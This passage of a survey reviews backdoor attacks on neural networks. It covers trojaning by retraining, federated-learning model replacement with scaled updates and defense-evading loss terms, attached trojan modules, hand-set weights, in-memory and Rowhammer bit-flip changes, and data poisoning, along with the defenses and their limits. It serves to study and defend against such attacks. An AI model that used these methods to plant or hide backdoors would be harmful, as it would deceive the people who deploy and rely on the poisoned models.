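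*Neural Cleanse* (2019) tested two of the released face networks and found attack success rates of 99.9% and 97.6%. Their clean accuracy was 70.8% and 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the network without a trojan. The loss of about six points is close to what the original paper reports for the square trigger, and more than twice its headline figure.

The age recognition network sorts faces into eight age bands, and the attack lowered the share it put in exactly the right band by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues' 2017 technical report, an earlier version of the paper, also gives accuracy when answers one band off count as correct. That fell by 8.5 points, to 80.6%. The altered network was right about as often as before, but more of its answers were off by two or more bands. A user who checked only exact matches would miss this.

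The sentence network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and the attacker wants the output to be positive. In the 2017 report, the trigger was the words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", starting at the 25th word. The researchers say they chose neutral words, though "ruthless" is usually negative. The success rate is inflated because it also counts any sentences that were already positive. With the single word "affirming" as the trigger, the rate was 75.3%, and it's unclear how much of this comes from the backdoor.

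In the speech attack, the trigger was a hissing "sss" at the start of the recording, which made the network classify one spoken number as another. In the driving simulator, the researchers had trained the network to steer slightly to the right when a billboard was in view, and the car eventually left the track. Steering is a series of decisions, so small errors can add up to a crash.

### Two simpler designs that failed

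Before using stand-ins for the training data, the researchers tried training the face network further on public photographs of other people, all with the trigger added. They used a method meant to preserve what a model has already learned. The network kept a clean accuracy of 73.5%, and the trigger worked on 99% of the new photographs but only 36% of images of people the network was originally trained to recognize. Liu and colleagues attributed this gap to the small weight changes that such methods make, which were enough to change the label for an unfamiliar face but not to override a label the network had already learned.

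In another attempt, they assumed the attacker had a small part of the training data. They trained altered networks on larger and larger subsets of it, fitted a curve to the way the weights changed, and extrapolated to the full dataset. An exponential curve gave the best compromise, with 64% accuracy on clean inputs and a 68% attack success rate. A quadratic curve gave 1% on both.

### What write access adds

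"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" includes a comparison that helps show why the attacker changes the network instead of just computing an adversarial example. It tests two triggers of the same size and transparency, one computed for an inner neuron and the other directly for the target person's output neuron. The inner-neuron trigger worked on 100% of the original images, while the output-neuron trigger worked on 18.7% of them and on 39.7% of external images.

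When the chosen neuron is in the output layer, there are no later layers to retrain, so the second trigger is in effect a universal adversarial perturbation for an unmodified network. Clean accuracy was 78.0%, the same as for the original network, which is consistent with this interpretation. The difference between 18.7% and 100% is a rough measure of what the attacker gains by changing the weights. It probably overstates the gain, because the researchers computed the pattern on a blank image, and a pattern computed on many real faces might have done better.

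The retraining also makes the trigger hard to defeat with image simplification, a defense proposed against adversarial examples. Reducing each color channel to one bit lowered clean accuracy from 71.8% to 30.4% but raised the attack success rate from 83.7% to 96.7%. Blurring worked better, and at the strongest setting it cut the success rate from 86.2% to 52.1% and clean accuracy from 69.0% to 59.9%. It did so even though the researchers had given this network extra training to counter the defense.

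### Less than a day, or more than three

The attack took about 87 hours, or 3.6 days, on the face network, the most complex of the five, according to the paper's timings. Computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes, making the stand-ins 5,000 minutes and retraining 218 minutes. The other four networks took between about two and seven hours each. The paper nevertheless says that the attack can trojan a very complex model "within a single day", while Liu and colleagues' conference slides give the more accurate "several days".

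Making the stand-ins takes nearly all of the time, because the attacker needs one for each of the 2,622 people and each takes just under two minutes. The mistake doesn't change the threat much. The researchers used a laptop without a GPU, and the attacker could split the work among several machines because each stand-in can be made independently. By the paper's estimate, training a large model from scratch takes weeks to months.

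### When the user retrains the copy

Users often adapt a downloaded model to a new task, as in the Swedish road-sign experiment in *BadNets*. Liu and colleagues tested this case by putting a backdoor in the age network, then retraining its last two layers to recognize gender instead.

| Gender network made from | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest age network | 76.7% | 74.8% |
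| Trojaned age network | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The trigger still did harm, since 56.0% is not much better than guessing between two answers. But the attacker could no longer choose the answer, because the age band that served as the target label doesn't exist in the new task. The test was also weak, because the user in effect retrained only one layer. The second of the two retrained layers is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and has no weights.

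More thorough retraining can remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues retrained the two released face networks with one pass over a clean 10% sample of the original data. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.9% for one network and from 97.6% to 0% for the other, while clean accuracy rose to 79.5% for both. Backdoors made by the BadNets method still had success rates above 93% after the same retraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trojaned networks are more fragile because the attack depends on a few specific neurons, whereas the BadNets method changes all the layers. However, the repair requires real training data, and many people download a finished model because they don't have any.

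The reliance on a few neurons also means that someone who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could find another that works. Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that would set off each backdoor. For the square trigger, they found one less than a tenth of its size, in a different part of the image. This search can also reveal a backdoor, because an unusually small pattern is enough to produce the target label. It flagged both face networks as backdoored.

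Liu and colleagues had proposed a check that required less computation: counting the network's wrong answers on labeled images. In the unaltered face network, the errors were spread almost evenly over the names, while in the altered one the target's name received noticeably more of them. Wang and colleagues found that this check consistently failed on one of their own backdoored networks, which classified traffic signs.

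### Getting someone to use the copy

Liu and colleagues call full access to a model "quite common nowadays", which is true of a downloaded copy. Altering that copy doesn't change the original on the publisher's site, so people who download the model from there are unaffected. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that attacks of this kind assume the attacker has changed the model before the victim receives it. The trojaning attacker doesn't need the training data or control over the original training, but does need to distribute the altered copy.

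The paper offers less on this point. The slides mention that people downloaded Mozilla's DeepSpeech model over 16,000 times in two months, but that shows demand for a well-known organization's model, not for a stranger's version of it. The researchers mainly try to make the copy look better than the original. During retraining, they added the public dataset that a user would probably test the model on. The altered face network then scored 1.6 points higher than the original on that dataset, and an altered version of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, scored 2.7 points higher. As the researchers acknowledge, these scores don't mean that the altered networks are better at classifying new images, because the networks were retrained on the same data used to test them.

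The trick also means the attacker needs data again, though only a public dataset, and it can weaken the backdoor. The attack success rate on original images fell to 67.2% in the face network, but was 99% in VGG16. Liu and colleagues did not upload the altered models to the sharing site the originals came from, for security and ethical reasons, so they did not learn whether anyone would have chosen them.

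## Model replacement: a participant in federated learning overwrites the shared model

The trojaning attacker has to get people to use the altered copy. In federated learning, many participants train one model together and a central server sends it out, so if a participant gets a backdoor into the model, the server distributes it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one participant could insert a backdoor in a single round of training by sending an update large enough to override everyone else's. They called this attack model replacement.

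Some writers also use "model replacement" for swapping a stored model file, on a download site or inside an app, for a backdoored one. Replacing a file in the Caffe Model Zoo this way, for example, would require write access to wherever the publisher keeps the file. In federated learning, the server adds the backdoor when it averages the participants' updates, so the attacker doesn't need write access to the stored model.

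### One round of federated learning

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word through federated learning, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition, according to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*. What people type is private, so it stays on their phones, which send the server only changes to the model's weights. A round goes like this:

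1. The server picks m of the n participants at random and sends them the shared model, G.
2. Each of them trains G briefly on their own data, which gives a local model, L_i.
3. Each sends back the difference L_i − G, called an update.
4. The server adds up the updates, scales the sum and adds it to the shared model:

G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ (L_i − G)

The global learning rate, η, controls how far each round moves the shared model. With n = 100 participants, 10 picked per round, and η = 10, the factor η/n is one tenth, so the new model is the plain average of the ten local models. A smaller η moves the shared model only part of the way toward that average.

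The server never receives the training data. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so the system may also hide individual updates from the server. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation does this by revealing only the sum of the updates.

### Scaling up the update

An attacker could train a backdoored model X on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, as in *BadNets*, and submit it like any other local model. In the example above, X would make up only a tenth of the new average. Averaging would remove most of the backdoor, and training by honest participants in later rounds would soon remove the rest.

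The attacker can work out what to submit instead. Call the submission L_a. The attacker wants the new shared model to equal X:

X = G + (η/n) · (L_a − G) + (η/n) · Σ_honest (L_i − G)

Solving for L_a gives

L_a = G + (n/η) · (X − G) − Σ_honest (L_i − G)

The attacker can't know the last term, which depends on updates that the other participants are computing at the same time. Close to convergence, though, it is nearly zero. By then the shared model fits the participants' combined data about as well as it can, so no single change would improve it for most of them. Each participant still pulls the weights toward their own data, but they pull in different directions and largely cancel each other out. Without the last term, the attacker submits

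L_a = G + (n/η) · (X − G)

For example, again with n = 100 and η = 10, a weight might be 2.0 in the shared model and 2.3 in the backdoored one. If the attacker submitted 2.3, the shared weight would move only to 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.03. The attacker therefore submits 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. If the honest updates cancel, the server computes 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.3, which is the backdoored value. The attacker does the same for every weight.

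If the honest updates don't cancel out, the result is X plus the step they would have caused without the attack. For example, if the nine honest updates to this weight add up to −0.4, its new value is 2.26 instead of 2.3. These steps are large early in training and small near the end, so the attack works best on a model that has nearly converged.

The server may not reveal n and η, but an attacker who takes part in several rounds can raise the scaling factor each time and check whether the backdoor appears in the next shared model. The factor doesn't have to be exact. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction tests, where the correct factor was 100, smaller factors still gave a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

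### Triggers that nobody has to add

Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly used what they call semantic backdoors, whose triggers can occur in unmodified inputs. Three of these backdoors each made an image classifier label one kind of car as a bird: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of vertically striped walls. In the word-prediction model, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence, so a user who typed "pasta from Astoria is" would get the suggestion "delicious".

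People other than the attacker can activate a backdoor with triggers like these without knowing it. The paper describes a hypothetical attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Using adversarial examples would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor would make every car that runs the shared model misread the unaltered advertisement. An attacker who wants more control over when the backdoor activates can choose a trigger that no one else has, such as an unusual pair of glasses.

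Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples because the attacker has to tamper with both the training and the input, but they overlook that the attacker can choose the trigger. Semantic backdoors also have an advantage over adversarial examples because the attacker doesn't need access to the input.

### Image and word-prediction experiments

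The researchers simulated federated learning on two tasks, image classification and word prediction. The images came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For word prediction, they treated each of 83,293 Reddit users as a participant. These users had an average of 247 posts each.

| | Image classification | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 2.7 million | 10 million |
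| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Picked per round | 10 | 100 |
| Global learning rate η | 1 | 800 |
| Scaling factor n/η | 100 | about 100 |

In the first test, one attacker took part in one round. The attack success rate in the next shared model was almost 100% on both tasks, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. An attacker who poisoned their own data but did not scale the update failed to introduce the backdoor. A single scaled update could also introduce ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

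The image result is based on very few pictures. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars, and the attacker trained on 27 of them. The researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. Only the attacker's training data included green cars, so no honest participant trained the model to label them correctly. They report that the attack still works when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor disappears from the model sooner.

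Model replacement also succeeded with a *BadNets*-style pixel pattern, while poisoned data alone left the success rate at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset. Training this backdoor took 20,000 ordinary images, far more than the 640 that an honest participant had. With fewer images, the model classified almost everything as a bird.

In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled several participants over 100 rounds. On images, controlling 1% of participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. In word prediction, controlling 0.01% of participants, or about eight people, gave an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants an attacker would need to match this with poisoned data alone: 400 (about 0.5%) in its introduction and about 2,100 (2.5%) in its results section. Model replacement therefore needed between 50 and 250 times fewer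 participants.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Honest participants keep training after the attack, so the backdoor can fade. One of the weaker word-prediction backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked after more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with unusual trigger sentences lasted longer. About 94% of the word-prediction model's weights represent individual words, and participants update only the weights for words in their own posts, so the weights for uncommon words change less often. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, but those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last.

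The image backdoors behaved oddly, in that their success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. This may be partly a quirk of CIFAR-10. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran the one-round attack on four image datasets with pixel patterns as triggers. The success rate was about 99% or higher with a scaling factor of 100 and below 3% without scaling. A hundred rounds later, it was close to zero on three of the datasets but near 70% on CIFAR-10, after the same dip and recovery. (The initial success rates listed for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, are identical for all eight triggers, which looks like a copying error.)

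Nguyen and colleagues also let eight independent attackers strike one after another, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor had almost vanished by the time the next attacker arrived. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the shared model's ordinary accuracy fell to 0.5%, which is no better than guessing and would be obvious to any user.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be a participant in training, be able to see the shared weights and submit any update, and be selected by the server in a suitable round. They don't need anyone else's data and don't control the averaging rule or how other participants train.

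Anyone with the right phone and app may become a participant, and the server sends the model's weights to the phones it picks. Submitting an arbitrary update is harder, because the app normally computes the update. The attacker has to modify the software on their own phone or infect other people's phones with malware. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who co-wrote the paper, later designed an attack that requires only a change to the training code, so the attacker doesn't have to be a participant.

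Participants are selected at random each round. In the image experiment, each participant had a one in ten chance of being selected. In the word-prediction experiment, a given user would be selected about once every 830 rounds, and a group of eight colluding users would have a member selected about once every 100 rounds. Gboard has about a billion installations, and Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems select up to 5,000 participants per round. With 5,000 selected per round, an attacker with one phone would wait about 200,000 rounds on average.

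A backdoor in the shared model may also take time to reach users. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that in production systems, a phone makes predictions with a different model from the one it is training. If the operator releases only some versions of the shared model, a backdoor that fades within a few rounds may never reach a user. Bagdasaryan and colleagues would still count the attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for at least one round.

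### Limits on the size of updates

A scaled update is noticeably larger than an honest one. In the one-weight example, the attacker submits a change of 3.0, while an honest change might be 0.3. The server can therefore limit each update's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, by shrinking any update that exceeds a threshold. If the threshold allowed a change of 0.5 in this weight, one attacker could move it only from 2.0 to 2.05, and reaching 2.3 would take six attackers in the same round.

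Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this defense on handwritten characters. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they gave honest participants correctly labeled examples of the inputs under attack. They found that norm limits, with or without a little random noise, weakened the backdoors without hurting overall performance.

This defense seems to work less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the experiment and extended it to other data. On handwritten characters, the backdoor's success rate was about 88% without a defense and 16% with a norm limit and noise. On Reddit comments, three backdoors succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with a norm limit. On tweets, the success rate was 43% with a norm limit and 35% with added noise.

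Bagdasaryan and colleagues had expected such defenses and raised two objections. One is that secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't check their size, and in 2018 nobody had an efficient way to combine the two. The other is that the attacker can adapt. An attacker who knows the limit can scale the update just up to it, or can train the backdoored model with a loss that also penalizes whatever the server treats as suspicious:

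loss = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

Here L_class measures errors on ordinary and triggered inputs, L_anomaly measures how unusual the update looks, and α sets the balance between them.

The researchers tested the first kind of adaptation against norm limits and noise, with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of those participants. Limits and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at predicting words. The defense was still useful, because five of the ten backdoors needed updates above 15, the limit in one of the tests.

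Other ways of combining updates have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average limits the effect of any one extreme value, but it cut word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Krum, a rule that keeps only the local model closest to its neighbors, made the attack easier, because an attacker can submit a backdoored model very close to the shared one and have the server adopt it as the new shared model.

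A later defense, *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), works with secure aggregation because it does not need access to individual updates. The server limits the magnitude of the averaged model's weights and adds noise to them. The researchers can then prove that a given prediction would not change if the attacker's alterations to the training data stayed below a certain size. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that this method reaches 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging, a loss few operators would accept.

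*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), titled in reply to Sun and colleagues, instead uses backdoors that affect inputs that seem easy to classify but hardly ever occur in training or test data. Honest participants therefore have little data that would correct the backdoors. The paper also proves that a model robust to backdoors would, in general, have to be robust to adversarial examples, which is a major unsolved problem.

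### The dispute over production systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning federated learning assumes far too many attackers. Some attacks need to control 25% of participants, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.01% a realistic maximum for attackers who submit arbitrary updates, because these attackers have to break into every phone they use, and 0.1% for attackers who only poison the data on a phone.

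For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Buying them would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with each new version of the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach many more phones, but would probably also control the server and so not need this attack.

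The word-prediction attack of 2018 used eight of 83,293 participants, or just under 0.01%, so it falls within the 0.01% limit. With an effective norm limit, the attacker would need about 5% of the participants in a round, which the 0.01% limit rules out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the server can enforce a norm limit and whether some backdoors can get past it.

The paper's experiments don't settle this, because they tested untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model less accurate for everyone. With norm limits, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of participants compromised. With plain averaging and 0.01% of participants compromised, the paper gives the loss on handwritten characters as ten points in its introduction and about two in its results. A small loss of ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a backdoor is present. In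 an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabeling data alone can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses, citing *Attack of the Tails*.

They also discuss federations of up to about 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, where everyone takes part in every round. They call attacks through manipulated updates impractical there, because an outsider would have to break into a bank's systems and stay undetected, and the members are bound by contract. This is a good argument that outsiders are unlikely to succeed, but a dishonest member already takes part in every round and runs its own software, so only the contract and the law deter it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a company training a recommendation model with its competitors might want the model to favor its own products.

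Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues have since drawn a more general conclusion from Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (March 2026), they call model replacement "less realistic in practical federated learning systems", citing *Back to the Drawing Board*. They say the attack typically requires privileged access and precise control over how the server combines updates. The 2018 attack doesn't require that control, since its attacker knows or guesses the averaging rule and chooses an update to suit it. Better reasons to doubt the attack's realism would have been that the attacker must be selected to take part and that the update is conspicuously large.

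Wehbi and colleagues consider it more realistic for attackers to send poisoned updates over many rounds. But in their simulations, up to 30% of participants were malicious, which is 300 times the higher of the two limits in the paper they cite. Without a defense, the attacks reached a success rate of 100%. The defense that Wehbi and colleagues propose, which gives less weight to participants whose updates look unusual, reduced the success rate to between 1.1% and 11%.

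## Inserted modules, hand-set weights and changes in memory

In all the attacks described so far, the backdoor comes from training. An attacker with a finished model can also add a backdoor without retraining it, by attaching a small extra network, calculating new values for some of the weights, or changing a few weights in memory while the model is running.

### A module that only looks for the trigger

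Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, leave all the weights of the victim's model unchanged and attach a second network, TrojanNet. It has four layers of eight neurons, plus one output for each label the attacker wants to control. Its only input is a four-by-four square of pixels at a fixed place in the image. Each trigger is a pattern of five dark and eleven bright pixels in this square. There are 4,368 such patterns, enough to give every label its own.

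The attacker trains the module separately, without the victim's model or data. The training set contains the 4,368 patterns and many other inputs, such as random patches of ordinary photographs, for which the correct output is all zeros. The attacker then connects the module to the victim's input and combines the two outputs:

y = softmax((α · y_trojan + (1 − α) · y_original) / τ)

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7 and τ to 0.1. Suppose a classifier assigns "stop" a probability of 0.95. Without a trigger, the module's output is zero, so "stop" scores 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, which is still the highest score. With the trigger for "speed limit", that label scores at least 0.7 and becomes the highest. Dividing by τ and applying the softmax changes the scores but not their order.

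The researchers attached the module to classifiers for traffic signs, faces and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every label a trigger. Every trigger worked 100% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. With the *BadNets* method, the success rate on traffic signs fell from 97.4% for one target label to 52.3% for eight.

But clean accuracy doesn't measure a side effect on the model's probabilities. By the published formula, if the original ImageNet classifier is completely certain of a label, the combined model gives it a probability of e³/(e³ + 999), or about 2%. With a trigger, the target label gets about 52%. A user who looked at the probabilities as well as the labels would see that something was wrong.

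Another limitation is that the module reads the same square of 16 pixels in every image. Tang and colleagues suggest sticking a trigger on a road sign, but a sticker seen from a moving car would rarely line up with that square. They acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to position and propose a partial remedy.

The design also works only if the user accepts whatever structure comes with the model, which the user in *BadNets* does not. Two detection methods, including Wang and colleagues' search for small triggers, failed to flag the module. Neither method checks the model's structure, where a separate branch from 16 pixels to the output is easy to see.

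Guo and co-authors used the name TrojanNet for a quite different method in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020). A secret key, which can be as short as a password, determines how to shuffle the weights in each layer, and the shuffled network performs another task. In an example from Gao and colleagues, shuffling turns a traffic-sign classifier into a face recognition network. The attacker has to train the network on both tasks together, and software on the machine that runs the model has to shuffle the weights.

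A module can also fit inside the victim network's existing structure. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) train a very narrow network to output a large number, such as 20, when the trigger is present and about zero otherwise. They write this network over an equally narrow strip of the victim's network, cut the strip's connections to the rest, and connect its output to the target label.

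Large networks can usually lose the strip with little effect on accuracy. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked every time and clean accuracy fell by 0.02%. On ImageNet, the success rate was over 99% and the loss of accuracy was under 1%. The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights, because almost any strip will work.

### Setting the weights by hand

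Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use neurons already in the network. Their method relies on the fact that single neurons can do logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) gives 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "a and b". In principle, an attacker could build any rule from such parts, but it is hard to do this in a trained network without damaging what the network has learned.

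In the final layers, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Switch off each neuron in turn, using about 100 ordinary images, to find the neurons the network can do without.
2. Among these, pick the ones that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger, and increase their incoming weights until the two sets of responses barely overlap.
3. Adjust the constant that each of these neurons adds, so that its output on ordinary images is close to zero.
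4. Increase the weights that connect these neurons to the target label.

The attacker can also replace a few filters in the earlier, convolutional layers with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly when the pattern appears. The third step protects the backdoor against fine-tuning, which hardly changes weights that have no effect on clean images.

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces. The success rate was at least 96% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about three points. The attack took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the most complex. With 50 images, it reached a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 images for a comparable result. For the CIFAR-10 and face networks, however, the researchers adjusted the trigger to suit the network,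 so the attacker could not choose it freely, as is also true of an attacker who trojans a model by retraining it.

Handcrafted backdoors were harder to remove than poisoned ones in some tests and easier in others. After five rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, handcrafted backdoors had success rates between 88% and 100%, compared with 82% to 100% for poisoned ones. After fine-pruning on house numbers with a checkerboard trigger, the handcrafted backdoor kept a success rate of 96% and the poisoned one 69%. On CIFAR-10 with a watermark, the handcrafted backdoor kept 81% and the poisoned one 98%.

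Wang and colleagues' detection method flagged the handcrafted digit networks only 10% of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. But a trigger that size covers more than 18% of the image, so a person would probably notice it.

### Changing weights while the model runs

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* assumes an attacker who can already run programs on the victim's machine, with administrator rights if necessary, and who knows the model's structure and weights. The attacker first retrains only a small number of influential weights in a copy of the model, then overwrites the same weights in the running model, leaving the stored file unchanged.

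The researchers changed 1,000 of the 46 million weights in a CIFAR-10 network, or 0.002%. The trigger then worked on 92.8% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. In a network that detects malicious PDF files, changing ten weights was enough. The trigger combined two harmless properties, the length of the author's name and the number of images. The altered network classified 93% of triggered files as harmless. Half of the test files really were harmless, so it must have passed at least 86% of the malicious ones.

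Changing ten weights in each layer of a steering network gave a success rate of 99.7%, but that figure overstates the effect. The researchers counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the target as a success, and the unaltered network already met that standard on a third of the images.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) classifies this as a black-box attack because the attacker can reconstruct the model from a copy of the victim's system. Its designers call it white-box because the attacker must know the weights. Both labels fit the same attacker, so readers can infer little from either about how hard the attack is.

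Bit-flip attacks use Rowhammer, a hardware flaw that lets one program's activity change bits belonging to another, so the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of the same machine, such as another customer of a cloud service, and knows the model's structure and weights. Flipping a single bit can change a weight greatly. In a common eight-bit format, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns a stored value of 5 into −123.

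In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) looked for the fewest bit flips that would create a backdoor. They emphasize that 84 flips in a network with 88 million bits gave the attack a 92% success rate, but those flips also cut clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3%. Keeping clean accuracy at 89.1% took 413 flips. They calculated which bits to flip and assumed that an attacker could flip any of them.

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found this assumption far too optimistic. Only about 0.036% of the cells could flip in the memory they examined in detail. If a backdoor requires one particular bit to flip within a page (a four-kilobyte block of memory), 128 megabytes will almost certainly contain a suitable page. The chance falls to 3% for two particular bits in the same page and to 0.003% for three.

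Tol and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor that needs at most one bit flip per page and tested it on real hardware. The backdoor took ten flips among 2.2 million bits. Their abstract gives a success rate of 92% and a clean accuracy of 89%, while their introduction gives 94% and 91%.

Real memory also flips bits that the attacker did not mean to change. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that these extra flips make earlier attacks, including OneFlip, a 2025 attack that needs only one bit, unreliable from one memory chip to the next. Their attack accounts for all the flips a particular chip will produce, so the attacker has to study the victim's chip beforehand. It had a success rate close to 90% on three chips, with clean accuracy above 83%. If accuracy fell to near 83%, a user might notice.

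### What each attacker can read and write

| Attack | Structure | Stored weights | Code on the victim's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang's module | Adds neurons and connections | Leaves the existing ones unchanged | Not needed |
| Handcrafted backdoor | Must know it | Reads and changes them | Not needed |
| Replaced strip | Must know it | Overwrites some without knowing their values | Needed only if the attack comes after delivery |
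| Live trojan | Must know it | Must know them, but changes only the copy in memory | Needed, with administrator rights if necessary |
| Bit flips | Must know it | Must know them, but changes only the copy in memory | Needed, with an ordinary user's rights |

None of these attackers needs the original training data, although most need some similar examples. The researchers disagree about which access is realistic, and tend to favor the kind their own attack uses. Rakin and colleagues consider access to training a very strong assumption. Tol and colleagues say that tampering with a model during distribution may be difficult and is easy to detect. Hong and colleagues start from the attacker in *BadNets*, a hired trainer.

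Qi and colleagues argue that people's own devices are easier targets than the professional systems companies use to train models. They also doubt that a malicious script on the victim's device could carry out the calculations many weight attacks require, which is a good reason to prepare the changes in advance. The live trojan attacker also does this but needs a copy of the exact weights, while an attacker who replaces a strip of the network does not.

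### Why not change the answer directly?

An attacker with administrator rights on the victim's machine hardly needs a backdoor in the model. The model's output passes through ordinary software before anything acts on it. The attacker could change that software to report a speed limit whenever the image contains a yellow square. This might take only a few lines of code, and it would not reduce clean accuracy at all. Tang and colleagues describe a backdoored model in much the same way:

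y = g(x) · h(x) + f(x) · (1 − h(x))

Here h(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, f(x) is the original model's answer, and g(x) is the attacker's. The formula works like an if-statement, so the attacker needs a reason to build it from neurons instead of writing it in code.

The objection applies less directly to bit flips, because an ordinary user of a shared machine can't edit the victim's software. But Tol and colleagues note that researchers have also used Rowhammer in other attacks, including gaining unauthorized access to another customer's virtual machine and recovering secret keys. An attacker who could do those things might have little reason to make a model misclassify an image.

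A better reason to change the weights is that they are distributed with the model. Someone who publishes a model usually doesn't control the software that other people run it in. A user can write all of that software, check every line, and still load a handcrafted backdoor with the weights. Tang's module is harder to distribute this way because the user must also accept its extra neurons and connections. Changes in memory aren't distributed with the model at all. They leave no trace in the stored file, but they disappear when the model is unloaded, and the attacker has to make them again.

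*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* argues that it may be impossible to tell what a set of altered weights does, whereas reverse engineers can eventually work out what malicious code does. The attacker still needs code to alter the weights, though, and an analyst who finds that code will at least learn that someone tampered with the model.

Hong and colleagues compare a model from an untrusted trainer to a compiled program, and argue that no automatic tool could find every backdoor in either. The comparison makes weights seem less unusual as a hiding place, since attackers can hide backdoors in software too. Weights are also readable to some extent. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program on detecting backdoors, describes classifiers that take a network's weight matrices as input and predict whether the network contains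 a trojan.

A defender who has the original model can detect a change without understanding the weights. Comparing a downloaded copy with the publisher's file, or the weights in memory with those on disk, would reveal even one flipped bit. But a user who hired the attacker to train the model has no clean original to compare it with.

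## Poisoning the data alone: from fifty face photographs to documents on the web

A developer who trains a model on poisoned data has no clean original either, even if nobody else has touched the weights. The attacker only has to get some examples into the training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, chose this route because they thought that accessing and changing a model would demand too much of an attacker. Their attacker doesn't know the network's structure or weights, has never seen the rest of the training data, and can add only a few labeled images.

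Their example is a company that uses face recognition instead of badges. The attacker wants the camera at the door to identify them as an employee who is allowed into more rooms.

### One photograph or a pair of glasses

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key and use two kinds. A single-instance key is one photograph, for example of the attacker. The attacker makes five copies, adds a little random noise to each, labels them with the target employee's name and puts them in the training set. The researchers tried this with a training set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In all ten runs, the network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. Accuracy on clean test images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the attack.

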